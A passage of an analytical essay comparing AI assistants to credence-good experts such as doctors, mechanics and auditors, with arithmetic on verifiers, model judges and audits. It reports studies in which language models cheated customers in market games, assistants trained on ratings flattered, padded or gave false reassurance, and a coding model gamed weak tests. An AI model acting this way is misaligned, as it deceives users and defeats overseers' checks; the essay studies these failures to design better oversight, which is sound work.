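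### Doctors with nothing to gain

If profit alone explained why experts mistreat clients, they would stop when they had no money to gain from it. Lu tested this in *Insurance coverage and agency problems in doctor prescriptions* (2014), a study of Beijing's top-rated hospitals in the summer of 2010. Hospitals there could sell drugs at a mark-up, and doctors' performance pay often depended on their hospital's revenue. Doctors usually earned nothing from a prescription if the patient bought the drugs elsewhere.

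Lu and an assistant visited doctors, posing as relatives of a patient who lived in another region. Relatives in China commonly consult doctors this way. In half of the visits they said they would buy the drugs at the hospital, and in the other half that the patient would buy them at his local store. They also varied whether the patient had government insurance. One of the two invented patients was a 66-year-old man with high blood sugar, high blood pressure and somewhat raised triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. The first two problems needed drugs. His triglycerides were well below the level at which guidelines recommend drugs, so prescribing a drug to lower them was overtreatment.

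| | Insured, doctor gains | Uninsured, doctor gains | Insured, no gain | Uninsured, no gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who prescribed the unneeded drug (percent) | 64 | 40 | 28 | 40 |
| Monthly cost of the diabetes and blood pressure drugs, both patients (yuan) | 425 | 299 | 325 | 307 |

The prospect of making money from a sale more than doubled the share of insured patients who got the unneeded drug, and it raised the cost of their other drugs by about 30 percent. It had no detectable effect on uninsured patients' prescriptions, perhaps because doctors expected them to refuse to pay a large bill.

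Yet 17 of the 50 doctors who had nothing to gain from a sale prescribed the unneeded drug, compared with 26 of the 50 who stood to gain. By this rough measure, about two-thirds of the overtreatment remained when doctors had nothing to gain. A third of doctors is too many to dismiss, although the two-thirds estimate is imprecise because each column of the table covers only 25 visits for the unneeded drug.

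We can't tell from Lu's experiment why doctors prescribed against the guideline even when they had nothing to gain. Some may not have known the guideline. The test results also marked the triglycerides as abnormal, and Lu notes that a patient who read them might well expect medication, so some doctors may have been giving the family what it seemed to want. Others may have prescribed out of habit after years in a hospital that profits from prescriptions. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a laboratory experiment in which professional car mechanics were more likely than other participants to supply unnecessary services, possibly because of rules of thumb they had learned in their training.

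Habit is the closest of these to what happens in a language model. An assistant's answer may never be rated, but the assistant still pads or flatters because earlier training rewarded it for doing so. It would do this even if the developer had stopped collecting ratings.

Other evidence from China suggests a larger role for money. Lu cites an audit study by Currie and colleagues in which removing doctors' financial incentives affected prescribing more than increasing patients' knowledge did. VoxChina's *Physician-Induced Demand* reports that when China stopped hospitals from marking up drugs, drug spending fell by 47 percent relative to hospitals not yet under the policy, but spending on other services rose by 32 percent. If drugs had made up 45 percent of spending before the change, a share within Lu's range for hospital revenue, total spending would have fallen by only about 4 percent.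 *Physician Agency in China* (2019) found a similar shift when doctors had to reduce drugs as a share of total spending. They cut drug spending but increased other spending enough to keep the total unchanged, and they did so only for insured patients.

A developer who penalises one fault in training should expect something similar. In the experiments with simulated users, a filter stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming success, and the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. The Chinese doctors presumably knew what they were doing and the model may not have, but both shifted to behaviour that was still rewarded.

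Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a study from India by Das and colleagues (2016) that found a positive correlation between prices and the amount of care patients received. This correlation is consistent with a profit motive, but it doesn't show how much unneeded care patients would still receive if providers had no such motive.

### Language models as sellers

Two studies have put language models in the seller's role. Both use the market game of Dulleck and colleagues with its original costs and payoffs, except that sellers who attract no customers earn nothing.

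*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, in single-round markets. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used the more recent GPT-5.1 for both sellers and customers. They simulated 50 markets in each single-round condition and 15 markets in each 16-round condition. The instructions used neutral language and called the two roles "Player A" and "Player B".

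Sellers in both studies received one of four sets of instructions. Some got only the rules and payoffs of the game, with no stated objective. Others were also told to care only about their own payoff, only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or only about the combined payoff of both.

In single-round markets without liability or verifiability, GPT-5.1 sellers always planned to supply the minor treatment and charge for the major one, whether they had no stated objective or were told to maximise their own payoff. The table shows results over 16 rounds in which customers could choose among sellers but not recognise them, alongside the human results from the original experiment.

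| Sellers | Undertreatment (percent) | Overcharging (percent) | Customer's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human students | 73 | 79 | 1.21 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100 | 62 | 1.61 |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100 | 99 | 2.50 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2 | 4 | 5.55 |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6 | 7 | 6.23 |

A one-sentence instruction made undertreatment rare instead of universal. Customers of the dishonest models still earned more than the human customers, mainly because competition drove the models' prices lower. When customers could recognise sellers, undertreatment by models with no stated objective fell only to 87 percent. Models told to maximise their own payoff still undertreated everybody, and customers kept buying even though this left them with less on average than staying out of the market would have.

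Claude 3.5 Sonnet also tended to cheat when it had no stated objective. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* recruited people online to play the seller in the same single-round game for real money. Between 15 and 20 percent chose to overcharge, and about 70 percent planned to treat every customer honestly. So the human sellers, who had a financial motive, were much more honest than the models, which had none.

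In one version, Claude received data from 300 human customers' decisions and instructions to maximise the seller's payoff. It set prices of 4 and 8, which left the seller a profit of 2 on either treatment, and then supplied the minor treatment every time. Doing so did not raise the seller's profit, and customers with a major problem lost the 10 they would have received from a proper repair.

The wording of the objective also mattered. Under liability, where sellers can still overcharge, Claude overcharged 92 percent of the time when told to maximise the total payoff, since a higher bill only moves money from one player to the other. When told to care about fairness, it charged the honest price 98 percent of the time. But when customers could see the treatment and sellers were not liable, Claude still undertreated half of the customers with a major problem, despite the same fairness instruction.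 "Concern for others" is therefore too imprecise to describe what made these models honest.

These results are weak evidence about how an assistant behaves with an ordinary user. The researchers gave the models a list of payoffs and told them to find a strategy for the game. Because the prompt gave no other objective, it could reasonably be read as an instruction to win. A user who asks about a mole supplies no payoffs, and an assistant trained on ratings usually has no information about what a rating is worth. The studies also didn't train the models on the outcomes of the game, so they can't show how training on ratings would change a model's behavior.

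These results weaken the objection that a model won't cheat because it has no use for money. Both models cheated for points they could not spend, and one sentence was often enough to stop them. The goal a model is given seems to matter far more than what it has to gain, and the company that builds an assistant has a great deal of influence over that goal.

### What the developer earns

The company that makes the assistant does earn income, so the profit motive may only have moved from the expert to the company. That motive can affect the assistant through the reward signals, the standing instructions and the choice of which version to release. This can happen without anyone at the company intending to harm users. A team that releases whichever version keeps the most subscribers is selecting partly for revenue, even if it doesn't think of it that way.

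Whether a company has a reason to do too much or too little depends on how customers pay. Under a flat subscription, the company earns the same from a short answer as from a long one, and the long one costs more to produce. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain that a mechanic who charges one price for every repair has no reason to fit an unneeded cooler, or to pretend that he fitted one. But unless he is liable for the result, he has a reason to fit only the gasket when the cooler is broken. A subscription therefore discourages unnecessary work and encourages answers that are too brief or come from a cheaper model.

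The company also wants subscribers to stay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a subscriber pays 20 dollars a month, that short answers cost the company 5 dollars a month and long ones 15, and that a tenth of subscribers leave each month. With short answers, the company makes 15 dollars a month for an average of ten months, or 150 dollars per subscriber. With long answers, it makes only 5 dollars a month, so the average subscriber would have to stay for 30 months to bring in as much. Padding would therefore reduce profit unless users liked it enough to stay three times as long. Flattery costs almost nothing to produce, so even a small improvement in retention would pay for it. P2 therefore looks like a bigger worry than P1 for a company that relies on subscriptions.

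Billing by the token (the small unit of text in which models read and write) has the opposite effect, because the developer earns more from a longer answer, much as a garage earns more from extra work. Evidence from medicine suggests that such fees matter. In American data cited by Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, doctors who acquired their own MRI scanners, and could bill for the scans, then ordered many more of them. Customers can usually see how many tokens an answer used, but not whether it needed them. If the model's reasoning is hidden, they also have to trust the count. However, the extra revenue affects the model only if the developer lets it influence training or release decisions, and a developer could charge by the token and still penalise length.

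An old way to reduce fraud in credence goods is to have one expert diagnose the problem and another sell the solution. An assistant that recommends a savings account it doesn't sell is already separate from the seller, but advertising brings in a third party, and a commission from the bank would end that separation. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an undercover study of life insurance agents in India, who commonly recommended products that paid them higher commissions over ones that suited the customer. In one setting, as few as 5 percent of the recommendations were suitable.

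OpenAI has publicly made a case for advertising, but advertising need not work like a commission. An advertisement that appears beside an answer without influencing it gives the company no direct reason to recommend the advertised product. It still gives the company a reason to want more conversations, because each one is another chance to show an advertisement. This would increase the incentive to optimize for engagement metrics, which can reward an answer that leaves out a step.

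Telling users about the payments may not be enough to protect them. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite research suggesting that when advisers disclose a conflict of interest, their advice can become more biased while clients become less likely to reject it. Users who see a "sponsored" label can discount the recommendation, but they still can't tell how much it differs from what they need.

### Reputation and customers who measure

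Companies also have commercial reasons to build honest assistants, and customers can reward them for it if they know which assistants are honest. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* tested this by letting human sellers delegate their decisions to Claude and choose its objective. Most sellers delegated, and a small majority of those chose an objective that included the customer's payoff as well as their own.

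In markets without liability or verifiability, customers who couldn't see the models' objectives chose a self-interested model 53 percent of the time, probably because its prices were lower. When customers could see the objectives, that figure fell to 11 percent, while the share who chose a model that maximised the total payoff rose from 20 to 58 percent. But sellers earned the most when every model was self-interested and customers didn't know it.

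The customers in the experiment could also trust what they saw, because the researchers controlled the models. A company's statement that it trains for users' long-term interests is harder to check. A good reputation can lead people to accept bad advice as well as good advice. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review a model by Fong and colleagues (2014) in which some sellers are always honest. The honest sellers make customers more willing to accept a recommendation, which makes cheating more profitable for the others.

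Reputation limits the faults people notice more than the ones they don't. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, but in Schneider's study of garages, the prospect of repeat business had no detectable effect on unnecessary repairs.

Business customers can notice more about an assistant's quality than individual users can. A shop that uses an assistant to handle refund requests can count how many customers write again about the same problem, compare two models on last month's requests and calculate the cost of each resolved case. If the assistant padded its answers, the shop would see a higher bill, and if it gave false reassurance, the shop would see more repeat complaints. The assistant is therefore not a pure credence good for the shop, and a developer who depends on such customers has good reason to care about results.

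If the same model serves businesses and the public, pressure from business customers may make it more accurate for everyone. But a developer can train a separate version for its consumer app, or a single model may learn to tell the two kinds of customer apart and answer them differently. Even a shared model would improve mainly at the work businesses measure. A shop that uses the assistant to handle refunds can find out within a month whether it handled them properly, but few companies have a reason to check whether its advice about somebody's marriage was right.

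## Whether logs, reruns and independent checks change the prediction

Once a repaired car has left the garage, nobody can easily find out whether it needed the new cooler. An assistant's developer, by contrast, can keep the question, the answer and every command the assistant issued, ask the same question again, and show the exchange to an expert. So premise 7 of the argument, that nobody other than the user checks the answers often enough to matter, could be false for assistants even if it is true for mechanics. Whether it is false depends on what a check can reveal.

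### Logs, reruns and verifiers

A log shows whether the assistant ran the tests it claims to have run, so it helps detect overcharging. It helps much less with padding or false reassurance, because the user has already read the whole answer and still can't tell what is wrong with it. Dulleck and colleagues similarly found that letting customers see the treatment had only a minor effect in the laboratory. A log may also include reasoning the model wrote before answering, but this reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer.

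A rerun shows whether an answer is stable, but a bad answer can be very stable. In the invented example of the tenant's deposit, an assistant trained on ratings gave false reassurance more than 99 percent of the time when no tenant discovered the mistake before rating. If someone asked it the same question a hundred times, almost all the answers would agree, but this would show only how strongly training had reinforced that answer.

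Reruns are more useful when the tester changes something that shouldn't affect the answer. Suppose one version of the question ends "my landlord can't keep the deposit, right?" and another ends "my landlord can keep the deposit, right?" If the assistant agrees with both, the tester can tell without legal expertise that at least one answer is wrong. This is an easy way to test P2, agreement with the client. Changing the clues about who is asking would test P4, the targeting of clients who judge least well. Researchers run similar tests by sending undercover customers to garages, but they need a car and an actor for every visit.

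The tester still has to guess which clues matter. In one of the experiments with simulated users, the model learned to give harmful encouragement to users whose favourite colour was red, a detail few testers would think to vary. An assistant that told every tenant the same comforting falsehood would also pass the test.

Only a verifier tells the user whether the answer was right or needed, which the user can't judge alone. Someone else often can. For example, a lawyer who has the lease may need only a few minutes to see that the tenant will lose the deposit.

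### How much weight a verifier needs

The invented example of long and short answers can show how much a verifier would help. On questions that need only a short answer, the long answer had a rating advantage of d = 0.2. Suppose a verifier scores an answer 1 if it classifies the length as right and 0 otherwise, and is wrong with probability e. In the reward, the developer gives the verifier's score a weight of a and the rating a weight of 1 − a.

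The short answer passes with probability 1 − e and the long one with probability e, so the verifier favours the short answer by 1 − 2e. The short answer earns more reward when

a(1 − 2e) > (1 − a)d

which rearranges to

a > d / (1 + d − 2e)

A perfect verifier therefore needs a weight of about 17 percent, and one that is wrong a quarter of the time needs 29 percent. If it is wrong half the time, no weight is enough, because its verdicts carry no information.

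The earlier formula for training with a drift penalty also gives the share of needless long answers after training. The table assumes an even split before training and a beta of 0.05.

| Verifier's error rate | Weight at which the short answer wins | Long answers, weight 0.1 | Long answers, weight 0.3 | Long answers, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 83% | 4% | under 1% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 93% | 45% | 5% |
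| 0.4 | 50% | 96% | 83% | 50% |
| 0.5 | none | 97% | 94% | 88% |

Without a verifier, the share was 98 percent. Even a verifier that gives random verdicts lowers it a little, but only because it dilutes the ratings. The developer could get the same result by giving ratings less weight.

A developer can have a verifier judge a random sample of answers and let ratings decide the reward for the rest. In that case, a is the share of answers checked. A perfect verifier could remove the incentive to pad by checking about one answer in six, provided the model can't tell in advance which answers will be checked.

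The verifier's weight has to be larger where users like the bad answer more. When nobody had discovered the mistake, false reassurance about the deposit had a rating advantage of 0.3 over the truth. A perfect verifier would therefore need a weight of 23 percent, and one that is wrong a quarter of the time would need 38 percent. Both weights are still fairly modest, so on this arithmetic a decent verifier makes the case for P1, P2 and P3 much weaker on checkable requests.

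### Mathematics and code

Developers already have very good verifiers for some tasks. In mathematics, they can give a model a problem with a known solution and have a program check the model's final answer against it. In coding, they can run the model's code against tests. The reward depends on the result, so a confident tone doesn't raise it.

Such a reward works only to the extent that the check covers what matters. A programming model that researchers rewarded for passing only two simple tests learned to write wrong programs that were harder to catch. Even a full set of tests can miss a security hole or accept needlessly long code. Similarly, a test drive shows that a repaired car runs, but finding out whether it needed all the new parts takes a further check. Excess work (P1) can therefore survive in code even when the developer has eliminated most outright failures.

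Some kinds of advice also have known answers. A developer could train an assistant on old tax returns that an accountant has since corrected, or on descriptions of moles that a laboratory has since examined. The next user with a mole won't be able to tell whether the reply is right, but the developer would have trained the assistant on cases with known answers. I think this is the best reason to doubt that assistants in medicine or tax will behave as mechanics do.

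Checking works less well for a question about a lease in a town with few court cases, and hardly at all for whether to leave a marriage, where there is no recorded correct answer and two sensible counsellors might disagree. The developer must then hope that an assistant trained to be accurate about moles will also be frank about marriages. It might be, but training could just as well teach it to be accurate only on the kinds of question that somebody checks.

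### Judges with the users' tastes

When no program can compare answers, a developer can use another language model to judge them. This is cheap enough to do millions of times, but the formula assumes that the verifier is as likely to fail a good short answer as to pass a needlessly long one. A judge that favors long answers for the same reasons users do will make most of its mistakes in favor of long answers.

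Suppose the judge passes 80 percent of needlessly long answers and 70 percent of correct short ones. Then no weight on the judge's verdict makes the short answer score higher, because users also prefer the long one. A developer who compared this judge's verdicts with users' ratings would find that they often agreed, and might take that as a sign of quality.

Average accuracy can also hide the problem. A judge that is always right on four-fifths of questions and no better than a coin toss on the rest is right 90 percent of the time overall. With a weight of 0.3, an assistant that could tell the two groups of questions apart would pad 4 percent of its answers in the easy group and 94 percent in the hard one. The hard group probably includes much of the advice that users also find hardest to judge.

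An AI judge may share users' biases. The reward model behind Claude 2, for example, scored persuasive falsehoods above corrections. But a later test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that a more recent judge need not have all the biases found in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

One way to improve a judge is to give it a rubric for each question, in which an expert lists the points a good answer should include and the mistakes it should avoid. For the tenant's question, the rubric might require the answer to state that the clause is enforceable, mention the deadline for disputing a deduction, and not promise that the money will come back. The judge then only has to check the answer against the list, so a warm tone doesn't help unless the expert has listed it.

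Rubrics can bring padding back, however. Suppose an expert lists ten points worth one mark each, of which only four matter to this tenant. A short answer that covers only those four gets 4 marks, while a rambling one that covers nine gets 9. To prevent this, the expert has to subtract marks for points the user didn't need, which is harder to judge and depends on the user. Experts who write rubrics naturally think about what a poor answer leaves out, so I expect rubrics to reduce false reassurance more than excess work.

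### A second opinion that nobody fears

Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, used a laboratory market to test whether customers can protect themselves from fraud by getting a second opinion. Sellers had to solve the customer's problem and could charge only for the treatment they supplied, so they could cheat only by overtreating. Fixed prices gave them a reason to do so by making the major treatment more profitable.

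Overtreatment fell significantly when customers could pay for a second opinion. When second opinions became cheaper, customers sought more of them, but overtreatment fell no further. The market as a whole gained only when second opinions were cheap, because otherwise customers' search costs used up what they saved by avoiding unnecessary treatment.

Second opinions have had less effect outside the laboratory. In *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) took desktop computers with damaged memory modules to 103 German repair shops. Some customers described only the symptoms. Others added that another shop had diagnosed the fault, either correctly as a hardware problem or incorrectly as an irreparable one.

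| What the customer said | Computers repaired (percent) | Average price of a successful repair (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the symptoms | 76 | 189 |
| Another shop found a hardware problem | 68 | 212 |
| Another shop found an irreparable hardware problem | 79 | 242 |

The repair rates did not differ significantly. Customers who mentioned another shop paid about 20 percent more on average, though only the false diagnosis raised the price significantly when analyzed separately. Bindra and colleagues suggest that repairers may expect a customer on a second visit to accept whatever they propose, or may take a wrong diagnosis as a sign of inexperience.

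Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report two more disappointing results. The Swiss dentists recommended needless treatment to a healthy patient 29 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the time when the patient said he was waiting for advice from dentists online. Life insurance agents in India gave no better advice overall to customers who mentioned another agent, but their advice improved when the other agent's recommendation had been poor.

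In these field experiments, the customer only mentioned a second opinion, so the expert could reasonably guess that nothing would follow from it. A verifier in training is closer to the laboratory market, because its verdict changes the reward whether or not the user asks for a second opinion. A user who pastes the assistant's answer into a rival chatbot may learn something, but this doesn't affect the assistant unless the user then goes back and rates the answer.

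The second expert also needs to be independent of the first. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Pesendorfer and Wolinsky in which diagnosis takes effort that clients can't see. There are so many possible treatments that two lazy experts would never guess the same one, so a client who gets two matching recommendations knows that both experts did the work. Two matching answers from one language model don't prove that it did the work, because it has the same tendencies both times. Matching answers from two companies' assistants are better evidence, but if both assistants learned from raters who like reassurance, the answers may match because both learned to reassure.

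Two honest experts can also disagree. Baumann and Rasch (2024), in *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, analyse a market where diagnoses may be wrong and customers can seek a second opinion. They find that more frequent fraudulent recommendations of major treatments may offset better diagnosis of minor problems. Similarly, a more capable assistant won't necessarily be more honest.

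### A route on a map

Taxi passengers in Athens could not tell a detour from the direct route, but Uber passengers can see the car's position and a suggested route on their phones. *Do digital platforms reduce moral hazard?* (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi, 2021) compared Uber trips in New York with taxi trips between the same places at almost the same time. On metered airport routes, taxis drove 8 percent farther than Uber cars.

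An earlier version of the study, Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2019), in *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?*, explains how they measured this. They matched 90,431 pairs of trips from the first half of 2016. Both trips in a pair had to start within 15 minutes of each other, and for addresses in the city the street, the direction of traffic and the nearest intersection had to match. They used short trips within Manhattan as the benchmark, since drivers there gain more from finding the next passenger than from a detour. Compared with that benchmark, taxis drove about 7 percent farther on metered airport trips when the passenger was local and 9 percent farther when the passenger was not. (The researchers knew only where the Uber passenger lived, and assumed that the taxi passenger on the matching trip was probably similar.)

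Better navigation by Uber drivers probably doesn't explain the gap, because it should have helped at least as much on the longer trips between Manhattan and Kennedy airport, where the gap was less than 1 percent. The gap also doesn't seem to come only from more honest people choosing to drive for Uber. The researchers followed 1,999 drivers who had switched from taxis to Uber, and on metered airport routes in 2016, taxi drivers drove about 5 percent farther than these former taxi drivers did. Many drivers therefore seem to have changed their behaviour when they changed employer.

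The map records where the car went, as a log would, but it also shows where the car should have gone. Passengers can therefore spot a detour themselves, and their ratings then carry information about it. This lets them judge part of a credence good. A developer could try the same with an assistant by showing users the result of an independent check before asking for a rating, though users would have to trust the check.

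It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the map, because Uber changed several things at once. Passengers rated nearly three-quarters of trips, and Uber considered removing drivers whose average fell below 4.5. Complaining was also far easier. Uber adjusted the fare on one trip in 170, most often for an inefficient route, whereas taxi passengers complained about one trip in 6,356. One of the three researchers worked for Uber.

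A flat fare can also stop detours. Taxis charged a flat 52 dollars for trips to and from Kennedy airport, so drivers earned nothing from a detour and took the direct route without anyone watching a map. Removing the reward for detours worked about as well as monitoring drivers. Meta did something similar when it made sure that its reward model gave little extra reward for longer responses.

Monitoring also left other incentives in place. Uber pays its drivers for time as well as distance, while a New York taxi meter counts time only in slow traffic. The matched Uber trips covered less distance but took about two minutes longer on average. Slower driving may be safer, and a passenger can't easily tell from a map whether the driver should have gone faster. Uber drivers also took slightly longer airport routes when surge pricing raised their fares, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that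 the platform's safeguards did not fully restrain them.

### Who pays the auditor

A verifier is an expert too, and its own work can be a credence good. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat have had this problem. The law requires heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor who visits three times a year, measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

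Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants. For a random half of the plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat a random fifth of the measurements without warning. In the second year, they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

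Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit, and many of the false readings sat just below it, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, so some auditors had probably not taken them. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most.

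Some auditors worked for both kinds of plant at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. Their training was the same in both places, and presumably so was their conscience, so these were not enough to ensure truthful reports. Rules against cheating were not enough either, since the old system already let the regulator strike off auditors for filing inaccurate reports.

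Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't tell which mattered most. Other evidence from the second year suggests that paying for accuracy helped on its own. The repeat measurements were probably important too, since without them nobody could have known which auditors to pay for accuracy.

This is good evidence for the part of P6 about independent checks, but the checks must actually be independent. A developer who hires an outside firm to evaluate its assistant, and can hire a different one next year, is in the same position as the Gujarati plant. A developer who builds a model judge can go further and adjust the auditor directly. If a team tries five judges and keeps the one that scores its new assistant highest, it has chosen its auditor for a favorable result, perhaps without noticing. The obvious remedy would be to have experts re-mark a random sample of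 the judge's verdicts, provided the judge's designers don't choose the experts or the sample.

### What checking costs

Expert checks are expensive. Meta trained its reward model on a million examples of users' reactions, which cost it very little to collect. If a lawyer or doctor spent ten minutes on each of a million answers, the work would take about 167,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for more than 80 people. Large developers could afford that, but they might not want to repeat it for every subject and every new model. They can collect fewer expert verdicts and train a model to predict the rest, but that model will make more errors on questions unlike those the experts saw.

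The verifier must also read what the user wrote. Someone who asks about an affair or a rash may not want a stranger to see the conversation. Deleting the user's name doesn't always protect their privacy, because good advice may depend on details that identify them. A developer can avoid the privacy problem by having experts judge conversations with invented users, but real people leave things out and misdescribe their problems. In the experiment with financial advisers, some participants confused growth stocks with value stocks, and a verifier who read only the transcript might have approved advice based on that mistake.

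Waiting for the outcome avoids some of these difficulties, but the tenant learns about the deposit a year later, by which time the developer has probably replaced the model. The result can still help train its successor if the tenant reports it. People who never find out that they received bad advice can't report it, and those who find out may have stopped using the assistant.

Outcomes are also noisy. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out that some diseases have no adequate treatment and that luck affects the success of others, so a patient who stays ill may still have had a good doctor. A repaired car may break down weeks later for an unrelated reason. Unlike a single patient, a developer can reduce this noise by averaging over thousands of cases, but averaging won't remove a consistent bias, such as disappointed tenants reporting back more often than satisfied ones.

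### Audits and liability

Governments can require some of these checks, or make somebody pay when advice goes wrong. An audit rule bears on the six predictions only if the auditor must assess the quality of answers. An auditor who examines whether a company follows its own safety procedures, or how it guards against misuse of its models, can write an accurate report without learning whether tenants are getting false reassurance. To find out, the auditor would have to sample ordinary requests, have independent experts judge the answers, and compare their verdicts with users' ratings. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the law should also specify who chooses the auditor and who repeats the measurements.

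Liability was the most effective protection in laboratory experiments, but nobody there had to prove that a treatment had failed. A tenant who wants compensation for bad advice has to show that the advice was wrong and that it caused the loss. The second is hard to prove if the landlord might have kept the deposit anyway because of a stained carpet. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer add that a long period of liability can make clients careless, since someone else will pay. Refunds are easier to arrange but protect users much less. Refunding a $20 subscription hardly compensates for losing a $1,500 deposit, and it gives the company little reason to prevent the next loss.

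Liability can also lead an assistant to do excess work. A company that must pay when its assistant misses something, but not when it says too much, has reason to add warnings to every answer and tell every user to see a lawyer. Warnings cost the company little to produce, so a flat subscription is unlikely to discourage them.

The person who faces the consequences of bad advice often has the most reason to check it. A lawyer who sends a client a letter drafted with an assistant will usually have to answer for what it says, so she reads it first, and she knows enough to notice mistakes. A tenant who asks the same assistant for advice has as much reason to check it, because he bears any loss, but he doesn't know how.
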